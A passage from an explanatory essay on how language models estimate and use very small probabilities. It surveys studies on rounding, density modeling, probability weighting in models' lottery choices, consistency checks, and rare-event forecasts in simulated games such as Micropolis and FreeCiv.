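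Jev's answers therefore depend on the question's format even when the facts are the same. Porcedda suggests that Jev behaves as if it had a third option, "I don't know", and drops it when it has to choose between "true" and "false". A correction based on this halves the error in the true/false format to 12 points, though Porcedda fitted the correction to the same questions used to measure the error. The hidden option is one possible explanation, and Porcedda does not claim to have found it inside the model.

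Porcedda doesn't give the smallest non-zero probability in the set. The examples in the paper are 0, 10.5%, 48.4% and 80%. A random generator produces the probabilities, and if it draws evenly between 0 and 100%, only about one of the 92 problems would fall below 1%. The score is also a difference in percentage points, so it too would barely change if a model mistook a one-in-a-million risk for a one-in-a-thousand risk.

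Brom and Weigang found that Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals. The smallest probability above zero it can return is therefore 1%, and one in a thousand and one in a million both become 0.00. They also found that about three quarters of its answers give exactly 1.00 to one option.

### Learning probabilities of one in two million

A language model can learn much smaller probabilities from examples. For *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues trained a small model similar to GPT-2 from scratch, using only numbers from zero to two million, written out in words. In the simplest experiment, every number was equally likely, so the model should have assigned each a probability of one in 2,000,001.

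The training sample was only a tenth the size of the full set, so the model had to generalize to numbers it had never seen. It did this well. The KL divergence between the true and learned probabilities fell from 0.228 to 0.0038. Ranga and colleagues estimate this divergence as half the average squared difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Assuming natural logarithms, 0.0038 implies the learned probabilities were typically off by about 9%, which is a very small error for a probability of one in two million.

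The model reaches a probability as small as one in two million by multiplying the probabilities of several ordinary words, such as "forty", "six" and "thousand", so no single word needs a probability that small.

The model did less well when a number's wording gave no clue to its probability. When the probability rose and fell in a cycle of three, the model failed to learn the pattern and treated all numbers as about equally likely. It learned a cycle of ten easily, because the last word of a number usually reveals its position in that cycle. The model also assigned too much probability to "one" and other numbers that often appear inside longer numbers.

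For a bell-shaped distribution centred on one million, the learned curve looked right on a plot, but the KL divergence was still 24.9 after training. Ranga and colleagues attribute the high divergence to the measure's sensitivity to probabilities near zero. Rare values are almost invisible on the plot, so it gives little evidence that their probabilities were learned accurately.

The study shows that this kind of model can represent and learn tiny probabilities. However, the model learned them as frequencies, from about 200,000 examples drawn from the distribution itself. Text about dam failures or pandemics contains no comparable sample.

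### Impossible and inconceivable events

Token probabilities can also separate events that people rate as equally unlikely. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 everyday phrases with different endings. For example, baking a cake inside an oven is probable, inside an air fryer improbable, inside a freezer impossible and inside a sigh inconceivable. Fifty people rated how likely the events were on a slider from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable ones, 5.0 for impossible ones and 4.2 for inconceivable ones, with no significant difference between the last two.

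On average, each of five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families gave the highest probability to the probable endings, followed by the improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. Word frequency doesn't explain this order, because the inconceivable endings were the most common of the four kinds in ordinary text. A simpler program that estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not reliably separate the four kinds.

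People can tell the last two categories apart when asked directly. In a separate test, 149 people sorted the phrases into categories and labelled 83% of the inconceivable ones "nonsense". The slider had no numbers and left little room near zero, so the ratings may have lost a distinction that people do make. A model's stated probabilities could lose information in the same way.

But ranking rare events correctly is much easier than giving them the right probabilities. A model that gives 2% to a one-in-a-thousand risk and 1% to a one-in-a-million risk ranks them correctly, but its probabilities are 20 times and 10,000 times too high. The ranking alone is of little use to an insurer deciding how much money to set aside.

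Temperature is a common setting that controls how random a model's output is. It divides all the token scores by the same number, which changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. At a temperature of 2, odds of 1 to 999,999 between two tokens become about 1 to 1,000, so a one-in-a-million probability becomes roughly one in a thousand. A test that looks only at ranking would not detect this change.

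The *Shades of Zero* experiment has no true probabilities to compare with the models' answers. Hu and colleagues mention one in a hundred, one in a million and one in a trillion as possible thresholds for improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, but only to illustrate a theory. Their measure also averages the log probability over the tokens in each ending. This keeps long endings from scoring lower just because they are long, but it gives a three-token phrase with a probability of one in a billion the same score as a single token with a probability of one in a thousand.

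The probability a model assigns to a phrase is different from the probability of the event the phrase describes. People often write about plane crashes because they are unusual, and about dragons even though they don't exist. A phrase's probability also depends on how many other phrases could take its place. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) gives an example in which a small model assigns "airplane" a probability of 0.55% after "is not" and 0.0033% after "is". Correcting for the number of valid alternatives changes these to 58% and 0.1%, which keeps their order but raises the ratio between them from about 170 to 580.

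Token probabilities are sometimes roughly right. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares them with how often people supply each word to complete a sentence. Words that 1% of people supply get a probability of about 1% on average, while words that 75% supply get only about 25%. The match at 1% is encouraging, but 1% is still ten times one in a thousand, and the comparison is with how often people choose a word rather than how often an event happens.

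### What forecasting models hold before they reason

For real forecasts, researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its token probabilities. One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from that activity without changing the model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a forecasting model's answer would turn out correct.

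On Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events, the probe's probabilities differed from accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.3 for the model's stated confidence. But the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, each method assigned the right answer the higher probability about 76% of the time.

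The probe may therefore have learned to correct the model's overconfidence without finding any new information about which answers were right. It had the advantage of learning from the outcomes of past forecasts. In a separate test on mathematics problems, the researchers used a model trained to state its confidence accurately and adjusted its stated confidence using past results too. The adjusted confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe.

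The evidence for hidden knowledge is stronger for another model, GLM-4.5-Air. Its probe was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, even after the researchers removed cases where the written reasoning had already revealed a probability. For the related GLM-4.7-Flash, the improvement could have been due to chance.

Sarfati and colleagues had a larger version of the Eternis model answer without reasoning first. Its immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions. Its stated confidence hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions, and reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. A single pass through the model gave the probabilities of its possible immediate answers. Most of the forecast is therefore determined before the model writes any reasoning, although the answer differs on a third of the questions.

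That single pass also revealed plausible answers that never came up in 50 sampled runs, so token probabilities do include possibilities too rare to appear in ordinary use. They were less helpful when the model's immediate answer was wrong, because the correct answer was usually missing from the list of candidates. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model lacked the correct answer, rather than having it and outputting a different one.

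None of this tests knowledge of very small probabilities. The probes estimate whether an answer is correct, and the smaller Eternis model was right about 37% of the time. The calibration check for that model grouped probabilities into ten equal bins, so all probabilities below 10% fell into the same bin.

Training a probe on rare events would also take far more data. Sarfati and colleagues trained each GLM probe on 11,835 answers. In that many independent cases, a one-in-a-thousand event would occur about 12 times, and a one-in-a-million event would almost certainly not occur.

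## Choices when odds or stakes change a thousandfold

An experimenter can test how a model uses a small probability by stating the probability in the question. The task then doesn't require knowledge of how often dams fail or banks collapse, and the model only has to use the stated odds, for example to price an insurance policy. Psychologists have given people such problems for decades, and researchers now give many of the same problems to language models.

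### How people respond to scale

William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups were told that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were at stake, and they answered $80, $78 and $88. The first group's answer works out to 4 cents a bird, and at that rate saving 200,000 birds would be worth $8,000. The essay *Scope Insensitivity* opens with this result, which has become the standard example of that bias.

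An experiment on drinking water, which the essay credits to Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, comes closer to the gap between one in a thousand and one in a million. The researchers raised the supposed yearly risk of death from chlorinated water about 600-fold, from 4 in a million to 2.43 in a thousand, but the amount people would pay grew only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If each payment removes the risk for one person for one year, people were offering about $945,000 per death avoided for the small risk and about $6,300 for the large one.

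The essay gives two possible explanations for why the number of birds has little effect on how much people pay. They may picture a single exhausted bird and pay according to how the picture makes them feel, or they may pay for the satisfaction of having done their part.

One reader of the essay objects that payments needn't rise in proportion to the stakes. Someone who would give $100 to save ten swans can't give $1 million to save 100,000, and each extra dollar is harder to give up as the sums grow. A person might also work out a fair share of a large collective effort and offer the same $50 for any big problem. This is a good defence of the answers to the bird question, but it works less well for the water question, because most households could afford far more than $15.

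The objection doesn't apply to forecasts, because forecasters give up nothing by stating a higher probability. Yet they have also given similar odds to an event happening within three months and within six.

### How probability weighting shrinks the gap

People also distort probabilities that they know exactly. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, describes this with a weighting function. In the theory, a person multiplies the value of an outcome by a weight w(p) instead of by its probability p. The version they published in 1992 is

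w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If the exponent γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The usual estimate of γ for people choosing between possible gains is 0.61, which gives the following weights.

| Probability | p^0.61 | Denominator | Weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 0.0603 | 1.0903 | 0.055 | 5.5 |
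| One in a thousand | 0.0148 | 1.0234 | 0.0145 | 14.5 |
| One in a million | 0.00022 | 1.0004 | 0.00022 | 219 |

These weights shrink the thousandfold gap between one in a thousand and one in a million to about 66-fold. Someone who used them, and valued money in proportion to its amount, would pay about $14,500 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1 million and $219 for a one-in-a-million chance. The fair prices are $1,000 and $1.

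When p is near zero, the denominator is almost 1, so the weight is roughly p^γ and a thousandfold gap in probability shrinks to a gap of roughly 1,000^γ in weight.

Probability weighting is therefore a milder problem than the one in the water experiment. With an exponent of 0.61, the weights of the two water risks would still differ 48-fold, but the payments differed only fourfold. Something other than weighting must account for most of the difference.

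The formula is unreliable for very small probabilities. With any exponent below 1, the exaggeration keeps growing as the probability shrinks, so the curve can't describe a person who treats a one-in-a-million risk as zero, as many people presumably do with some risks.

### Lotteries given to models

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted this curve to language models. They described a gamble, such as a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, and asked the model to choose between it and each of seven sure amounts. The point where the model's choices switch shows which sure amount it treats as equal to the gamble. They did this 100 times in each of 56 settings, then looked for the curve that best reproduced the switching points.

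Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo gave answers consistent enough to analyze. Neither distorted the probabilities of gains. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo overweighted low probabilities and underweighted high ones more than people do. Its answers about losses were less stable than GPT-4's, so the curve fitted to them is less certain.

The accurate weighting of gains may be less impressive than it looks. The sample prompt that Ross and colleagues reproduce includes the gamble's expected value (its average payoff). If the prompts for gains did too, a model could have compared two sums of money without weighing any probability. The researchers also can't rule out that the models had memorized the original studies. The smallest probability in their printed examples is 10%, a hundred times one in a thousand.

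Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested whether prospect theory describes models' choices at all. They took 35 pairs of lotteries from an experiment on people in Vietnam and gave each pair to seven models 256 times. To get quick, intuitive answers, they told the open models not to reason and the two commercial models not to calculate expected values. The theory's predictions fell short of the researchers' standard for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They met it for the other five models, but those models' exponents differed enormously.

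| Who chose | Fitted exponent | A thousandfold gap would become |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 0.685 | 112-fold |
| Mistral-7B | 0.577 | 52-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.814 | 276-fold |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.867 | 398-fold |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.888 | about 460-million-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.645 | about 86-billion-fold |

The last column extends each curve down to one in a thousand and one in a million. The smallest probability in the lotteries was 10%, so these values should not be read as predictions, but they do show that choices at ordinary odds reveal little about rare events. The curves for Mistral-7B and GPT-5 mini passed the same test of fit, yet Mistral-7B's exaggerates a one-in-a-thousand chance about 18-fold, while GPT-5 mini's shrinks it to about one in 460 million, which amounts to ignoring it. The two highest exponents may also be unreliable, because those two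 models' estimates for loss aversion (how much more a loss counts than an equal gain) appear to be at the limits of the fitting procedure.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 16 classic psychology problems to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, 100 times each. One problem offers a choice between a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $5,000 and a sure $5, and then between the same chance of losing $5,000 and a sure loss of $5. A person who overweights small probabilities will gamble on the gain but pay $5 to avoid the gamble on the loss, and so might buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy.

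In the April 2025 draft by Bini and colleagues, none of the four largest models ever showed this human pattern. GPT-4 gave the answer they class as rational 92% of the time, Llama 3 70B gave it 28% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never gave it. In a similar problem with even odds, "rational" means taking the sure option both times. If it means the same here, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro must have risked losing $5,000 every time to avoid paying $5, which is the opposite of buying insurance.

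This doesn't prove that they gave the risk too little weight. Each gamble is worth exactly $5 on average, so a risk-neutral model that weighted the probability perfectly would have no reason to prefer either option. The label "rational" depends on assuming that a sensible chooser dislikes risk. Asking models for a price would reveal more, because a fair price for the chance of $5,000 is $5 at one in a thousand and half a cent at one in a million. Bini and colleagues' problem uses only one small probability, so it can't show whether the choice would change with a smaller one.

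More broadly, they found that a model can get better at reasoning about probabilities while its choices become more like the flawed choices people make. Ten of the 16 problems test beliefs, such as whether a model understands that small samples vary more than large ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro did so for two. Across the four model families, the newer models' share of rational answers was about 41 percentage points higher on beliefs and about 23 points lower on preferences, the group of problems that includes the $5,000 gamble. None of these models is current, and the trend may not have continued.

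Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor helped only a little, making its answers more rational by about four points on preferences and three on beliefs. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human biases to that instruction lowered the share of rational answers on the problems drawn from prospect theory by about 29 points.

### Larger stakes, alone and side by side

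An early informal test with GPT-3.5 varied the size of a problem instead of its odds. Each affected employee lost a day of work a week, and the model had to suggest what share of revenue the company should spend on solving the problem. The suggested share didn't rise in proportion to the number of employees affected, and it stopped rising once the problem reached a quarter of the workforce. When all the questions came in one chat, this insensitivity to the number affected disappeared.

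Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found a similar effect of comparison in newer models. They asked models to rate, on a scale from −50 to 50, how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12. They summarized the ratings with another exponent, where 1 means that the rating grows in proportion to the money. The ratings are not evidence that a model has feelings.

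When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each amount in a separate prompt, their exponents were about 0.16 to 0.20, so a 60-fold larger amount got roughly twice the rating. When the same models rated all the amounts in one prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so a 60-fold larger amount got a rating about 35 to 55 times as high. Showing a model its own earlier ratings produced exponents in between. The other seven chat models also gave strongly compressed ratings when they saw one amount at a time, but Marks and Vollberg tested only GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 with all the amounts in one prompt.

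A compressed rating is not necessarily a mistake, since winning £12 need not feel 60 times as good as winning 20p. A scale that changes with the number of amounts in the prompt is harder to defend. The bird experiment has the same design as the separate prompts, because each group saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with. A model asked to rate the seriousness of 50 hazards in 50 separate conversations may give compressed answers for the same reason. Listing the hazards together might help, although Marks and Vollberg tested only amounts of money.

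The models' choices were much more sensitive to the amounts than their ratings were. Five of the nine models chose a gamble over a sure sum at least 94% of the time when the gamble was worth more on average, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. A choice puts two amounts side by side, which probably helps. All the gambles were 50:50, though, so the experiment tested how models respond to stakes but not how they respond to small probabilities.

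Larger stakes don't always justify a different choice. If every payoff in a game is multiplied by ten, the best strategy stays the same for a player who values twice the money twice as much. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that models changed how often they cooperated when the payoffs were scaled. The pattern depended mostly on the model, and four of the five main models were most sensitive to scale in English. The models' responses partly cancelled out, so averaging over them hid much of the effect. A single figure for how language models respond to stakes could be misleading for the same reason.

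Irrelevant details can also change a choice when the options stay the same. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Some prompts framed the purchase as a pleasure and others as a practical matter. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product under the pleasure framing. Step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the effect in the four models the researchers checked, and it increased the effect in two. Larger models were not reliably less susceptible either, as the effect was about three times as strong in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

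In the experiment, which included no probabilities, the framing had the most influence when a model was otherwise close to indifferent. If a tiny probability barely affects a model's decision, a stray phrase in the prompt could outweigh the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million.

### The same odds in words and numbers

A decision should not depend on how the odds are expressed. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the percentages in their lotteries with phrases. To find the percentage each model treated as equivalent to each phrase, they first offered the model a choice between a numerical chance of winning $100 and a chance described in words, such as "unlikely to win $100". The equivalent percentage is the one at which the model picks the two options equally often.

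Some of the values were surprisingly low. Choices by both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash implied a probability of about 4% for "possible", whereas the 19 models in Petridis and colleagues' survey gave an average of about 51% when asked directly for a number. The two studies used different models, but the gap is so large that the method probably matters too. Models may tend to choose a stated probability over one they have to estimate. Bini and colleagues found this tendency in all four of their largest models, which always chose to bet on an urn with a known mix of balls over one with an unknown mix. Values inferred from choices may therefore reflect both a phrase's meaning and a tendency to avoid unknown odds.

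The method also can't distinguish between probabilities below 5%, the lowest numerical chance offered. If a model always prefers that 5% chance to the phrase, the calculation puts the phrase at 2.5%, halfway between 0 and 5%. This is how "highly unlikely" got a value of 2.50% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shows only that the model treated the phrase as less than 5%. A phrase that the model took to mean one in a million would have received the same value.

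Wang and colleagues then put phrases into the original lotteries for the five open models and fitted the curve again. The exponents changed, sometimes by a lot. Qwen2.5-32B's exponent was 0.867 with numbers and between 0.614 and 0.812 with words, depending on which options used the words. If the curve held for rare events, a thousandfold gap would shrink to 398-fold at the highest of these exponents and 68-fold at the lowest.

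The researchers conclude that the same odds lead to different decisions when given in words instead of numbers. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because some phrases were poor matches for the percentages they replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" replaced a 10% chance, although the model's choices implied a probability of 46% for the phrase. The researchers rescaled each pair of phrases to add up to 100%, which lowered that figure to about 32%, still about three times the original chance. The lotteries therefore differed in their odds as well as their wording. The theory also fitted this model's choices poorly in the two versions with the lowest exponents.

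One in a million can also be written as 0.0001%, 0.000001 or 10⁻⁶, and one misplaced zero changes it tenfold. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) sets out the principle that rephrasing a question should not change a forecast. Bini and colleagues write their small probability as a decimal, while Ross and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use percentages, and none of them repeats a lottery in a second numerical format. Researchers could test the effect of format by asking a model to price the same insurance policy with the risk written in each form. Any consistent difference between the prices would be an error, whatever the model's attitude to risk.

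### Longer periods and combined events

The odds of real events are rarely known, but forecasts of them can still contradict one another. The 2023 paper on consistency checks includes a check for quantities that can move in only one direction. For instance, the total number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't fall from one year to the next. Likewise, the probability that an event will have happened by a given date can't fall as the date moves later.

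For small risks, this check lets a great deal through. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day, and the days are independent, its chance of happening within n days is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

A daily risk of one in a million comes to almost exactly one in a thousand over 1,000 days. A model that answers "0.1%" for both tomorrow and the next 1,000 days passes the check that its forecast doesn't fall as the period gets longer, but if the risk is steady, at least one of the two answers is badly wrong.

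A stricter check would require the probability to grow with the period. If a risk is steady, doubling the period from three months to six raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.1999%, and one of 10% to 19%. But many risks aren't steady. The chance that a rocket explodes depends mostly on whether a launch falls within the period, so doubling the period may add almost nothing. The stricter check therefore suits hazards such as earthquakes and equipment failures better than scheduled events. It also needs several periods that differ by large factors, since a forecaster who doubles the probability between three months and six may still give the same probability for ten years and a hundred.

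Combining two events can also create a thousandfold gap, without assuming that risks stay steady. If event A has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and event B has a one-in-a-thousand chance once A has happened, the chance of both is one in a million. A model can do this multiplication correctly even if its estimates for A and B are wrong.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures contradictions of this kind by how much an imaginary trader could gain from them. The trader replaces the model's three forecasts, for A, for B given A, and for both A and B, with a consistent set. A well-chosen set scores better than the model's forecasts by the same amount whatever happens, and a larger guaranteed gain indicates a worse contradiction.

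Suppose a model answers 0.1% when asked for the probability of A, of B given A, and of both. Its forecast for both is then a thousand times what its other two answers imply, but under the logarithmic score the trader's guaranteed gain is only about 0.0014 bits. If the model instead gives 50% for A, 50% for B given A and 30% for both, when the last figure should be 25%, the gain is about 0.0045 bits. The penalty for a five-point error in the middle of the scale is therefore about three times the penalty for a thousandfold error near zero. Dividing the forecast for both by the forecast for A would reveal the thousandfold error, because the result is 1 when it should be 0.001.

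## Rare events in simulated worlds

Consistency checks can show that a model's forecasts contradict one another, but not which forecast is wrong. In a simulated world, researchers can identify the wrong forecast by rerunning the simulation to estimate the true probabilities.

This kind of test has become more useful as language models have improved at ordinary forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones. It will probably decline on rare events, because a forecaster can do well on elections without having to tell 1% from 0.1%.

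Lee and colleagues tested 24 models with three simulators in ForecastBench-Sim: a city-building game, a strategy game and a disease model. The rare-event results come from the two games.

### From replays to a probability

The city-building game is Micropolis, the open-source release of the original SimCity from 1989. A player would normally act as mayor, but here nobody builds or demolishes anything, and the city carries on by itself through floods, tornadoes, plane crashes and the occasional monster. The experiment had five steps:

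1. The researchers loaded one of the game's ready-made cities and ran it for 20 game years. The game's random number generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same city with the same seed always has the same history.
2. They paused the city and copied the program's memory.
3. They produced a text report on the paused city, with its population, traffic, pollution and other measures, the history of these measures, and a log of past disasters.
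4. They gave each model the report and asked for the probabilities of later events, such as a nuclear meltdown within the next ten game years.
5. They restored the copied memory 1,000 times, each time with a new seed, and let the city run on. The share of these replays in which an event occurs is the estimate of its true probability. If a meltdown occurs in 15 replays, the estimate is 1.5%.

A thousand replays of one paused city take less than two minutes on a single processor core. The estimates are good but not exact. For example, fifteen meltdowns in 1,000 replays are compatible with a true probability from about 0.8% to 2.5%.

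An earlier version of the benchmark, which Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, continued each game only once. For an event with a 1.5% chance, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 1% or 30% was the better forecast.

For the new version, the researchers used 15 cities and paused each one after 20 game years and again after 30. At each pause, they asked 25 yes-or-no questions for each of four periods, ranging from three to ten years, for a total of 3,000 questions per model. They sorted the questions by how often each event occurred in the replays.

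| Share of replays with the event | Questions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 826 | Left out of both sets |
| Above 0 and up to 5% | 940 | Tail set |
| Between 5% and 95% | 983 | Mid-range set |
| 95% or more | 251 | Left out of both sets |

### Fifteen cities without a mayor

All 24 models overestimated the rare events. The true probabilities in the tail set averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, about three to 20 times too high.

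The penalty for these errors depends heavily on their size. If an event's true probability is 1.5%, the penalty is about 0.025 excess bits for a forecast of 5%, 0.087 for 10% and 0.42 for 30%. A forecast of 0.1%, which is 15 times too low, has a penalty of about 0.039 bits, roughly the same as a forecast of 6%.

No model beat a forecaster who answers 5% to every question in the tail set. This is a demanding comparison, because someone who always answers 5% has made use of the fact that every probability in the set is 5% or less, and the models didn't know that. But the result can be used to work out how other fixed answers would have scored. If a forecaster gives every question the same probability f, the average excess is

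C − q̄ log₂ f − (1 − q̄) log₂(1 − f)

where q̄ is the average true probability and C is the same for every f. The fixed answer of 5% scored 0.035 bits and q̄ is about 1.5%, which is enough to find C and fill in the first and third rows below.

| Forecaster | Average excess bits on the city tail set |
|---|---|
| Always 1.5% | about 0.01 |
| Always 5% | 0.035 |
| Always 0.1% or less, including zero | about 0.05 |
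| GPT-5.5, the best model | 0.048 |
| Base rate | 0.124 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, the worst model | 0.599 |

A model that gave every rare event a probability of zero would therefore have scored about as well as the best of the 24. It would avoid an infinite penalty only because the scoring raises every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1%.

The table also shows that the tail score gives little reward for telling rare events apart. A forecaster who knew the exact probability of every question would score zero, only about 0.01 bits better than one who answered 1.5% every time. The models lost between 0.048 and 0.599 bits. Their scores depend almost entirely on how high their estimates were overall, and giving a 5% risk a higher estimate than a 0.1% risk hardly affected them.

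The base rate is a fairer comparison than the fixed 5%. For each question, it is the average probability of the same event over the same period in the other 14 cities. It uses nothing from the city's own report, and it doesn't assume that the event is rare. Sixteen of the 24 models beat it.

More capable models overestimated less. Lee and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks into one number. Index scores had a correlation of −0.68 with models' average forecasts on the tail set. More capable models also had better tail scores, with a correlation of 0.75, and the correlation was similar (0.71) for only the events with a probability of 1% or less.

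This could mean that capable models are better at judging rare events, or only that they tend to give lower numbers. The mid-range questions are a partial check. Models that ranked high on them generally also ranked high on the tail set, with a correlation of 0.76, which suggests skill. But the mid-range questions had an average probability of only 28%, and most were below 25%, so a tendency to give low numbers would have helped on both sets.

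Lee and colleagues also quizzed the models on the game, asking them to mark 206 statements about the Micropolis engine as true, false or unknown. Among equally capable models, those that knew more about the engine made better mid-range forecasts, with a partial correlation of 0.59. For tail questions, the partial correlation was only 0.12. If the tail score mainly measured an understanding of when disasters happen, knowing the engine should have helped more. The evidence is weak because it comes from 24 models and a single quiz, and one of those models, Claude Fable, drafted the quiz and got the top score.

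### A habit of low numbers

The strategy game makes it easier to distinguish forecasting skill from a tendency to give low probabilities. FreeCiv is an open-source game modeled on the Civilization series, in which rival civilizations found cities, make discoveries and fight wars. Lee and colleagues had the computer play all five civilizations in eight games. They paused each game at turn 60 and ran it 1,000 times from there to turn 210.

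Of 23,241 possible questions, 300 were chosen for the tail set, 750 for the mid-range set and 50 to cover events with a probability of at least 95%. The mid-range questions were spread evenly over probabilities from 5% to 95%, so a model that always gave low numbers would do badly on them. Half the tail questions were about events with a probability of 1.3% or less, and a tenth were about events with a probability of about 0.1%.

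The true probabilities in the tail set averaged 2%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best tail score, 0.151 bits. Answering zero every time would have scored below about 0.1 bits, better than all 24 models.

The forecasts rose far too little as events became more likely. The models' average forecast was 21% for events with a true probability of about 2%, 26% for those around 9%, and 38% for those around 91%.

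Many models that did well on rare events did badly on the rest. The table shows the three best models on the tail set, then the three best on the mid-range set. Lower scores are better, and ranks are out of 24.

| Model | Tail, excess bits | Mid-range, excess Brier | Near-certain, excess Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.151 (1st) | 0.173 (22nd) | 0.546 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.180 (2nd) | 0.192 (23rd) | 0.664 |
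| Claude Fable | 0.206 (3rd) | 0.166 (20th) | 0.508 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.397 (18th) | 0.103 (1st) | 0.263 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.393 (17th) | 0.108 (2nd) | 0.271 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.442 (22nd) | 0.111 (3rd) | 0.368 |

Across all 24 models, the tail and mid-range rankings had a correlation of −0.70, so models that did well on one set tended to do badly on the other. This happened because models with low forecasts on the tail set also had low forecasts on the mid-range set. Lee and colleagues ranked the models by average forecast on each set and found a correlation of 0.94 between the two rankings. A good tail score can be misleading. GPT-5 Nano is one of the less capable models in the test and answered "unknown" to 98% of the statements in the Micropolis quiz, yet it came second on rare events in the strategy game and last on near-certain ones.

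No model did well on near-certain events, which had an average probability of 98%. The models' average excess Brier score was 0.406, which corresponds to a typical error of about 64 percentage points. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.233, better than every model.

In this game, then, a good tail score mostly reflects a habit of giving low numbers. More capable models followed the true probabilities somewhat better on the mid-range set, but the best correlation between one model's forecasts and the truth was only 0.27. The base rate's correlation, using a rate taken from the other seven games, was 0.47. The link between capability and the tail score was also weaker than in the city game, at 0.34, and could be due to chance.

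The models forecast some kinds of rare event much better than others. They lost an average of 0.057 bits on questions about civil wars and 0.624 bits on questions about whether a civilization would have a particular form of government on a given turn. For an event with a 2% chance, those losses correspond to forecasts of about 9% and 41%. The models may have recognized civil war as a rare kind of event, whereas a form of government sounds ordinary and is rare only because of how the computer plays.

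### Questions chosen by their true probability

The models' errors look worse than they are because Lee and colleagues sorted the questions by a probability that the models couldn't determine exactly. The replays start from the complete saved game, but the models are given only a report on it.

Suppose two games produce identical reports at turn 60, but a civil war has a 1% chance in one and a 19% chance in the other because of details the reports leave out. The best forecast from the report is 10% for both. Only the question about the first game enters the tail set, where a forecast of 10% looks ten times too high. Likewise, even the best forecasts for near-certain events will look too low.

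In the strategy game, the base rate averaged 17% on the tail set, compared with 21% for the models and a true average of 2%. A forecaster who reported the averages from the other seven games would have overestimated rare events nearly as much as the models did. Much of the overestimate on the tail set could therefore come from the selection of questions.

That explanation doesn't work for the mid-range set, where the base rate averaged 48% and the true probabilities 50%, but the models' forecasts averaged only 31%. The models probably didn't misread the reports either. When Lee and colleagues asked nine models about the current state of the game in the June version, most answered perfectly or nearly so. The models seem to have understood the position but not how much it would change. For instance, captured cities and completed wonders were very rare before turn 60 but became common later.

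The tail set can't be used to test calibration, because a calibration test groups questions by forecast instead of true probability. Lee and colleagues did group questions by forecast for the strategy game's mid-range set. Forecasts below 10% averaged 4.9%, but the events happened in 43.6% of the replays. However, the mid-range set includes only events with a probability above 5%, so it leaves out the questions on which a forecast of 4.9% would have been about right.

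The city game is better suited to this test because the researchers asked the same 25 questions about every paused city, regardless of the answers. Grouping all 3,000 forecasts by the probability the model gave would show whether events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. In the one check that included all 3,000 questions, more capable models again scored better, with a correlation of 0.80 for excess bits.

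### One question or fifty

The number of questions in a prompt changes the size of the overestimate. In the main city experiment, models answered 50 questions in each prompt. Lee and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with eight models and five cities, and varied the number of questions from one to 100.

| Questions per prompt | Tail, excess bits | Mid-range, excess Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.241 | 0.078 |
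| 2 | 0.154 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| 7–8 | 0.138 | 0.062 |
| 14–15 | 0.131 | 0.065 |
| 25 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.134 | 0.067 |

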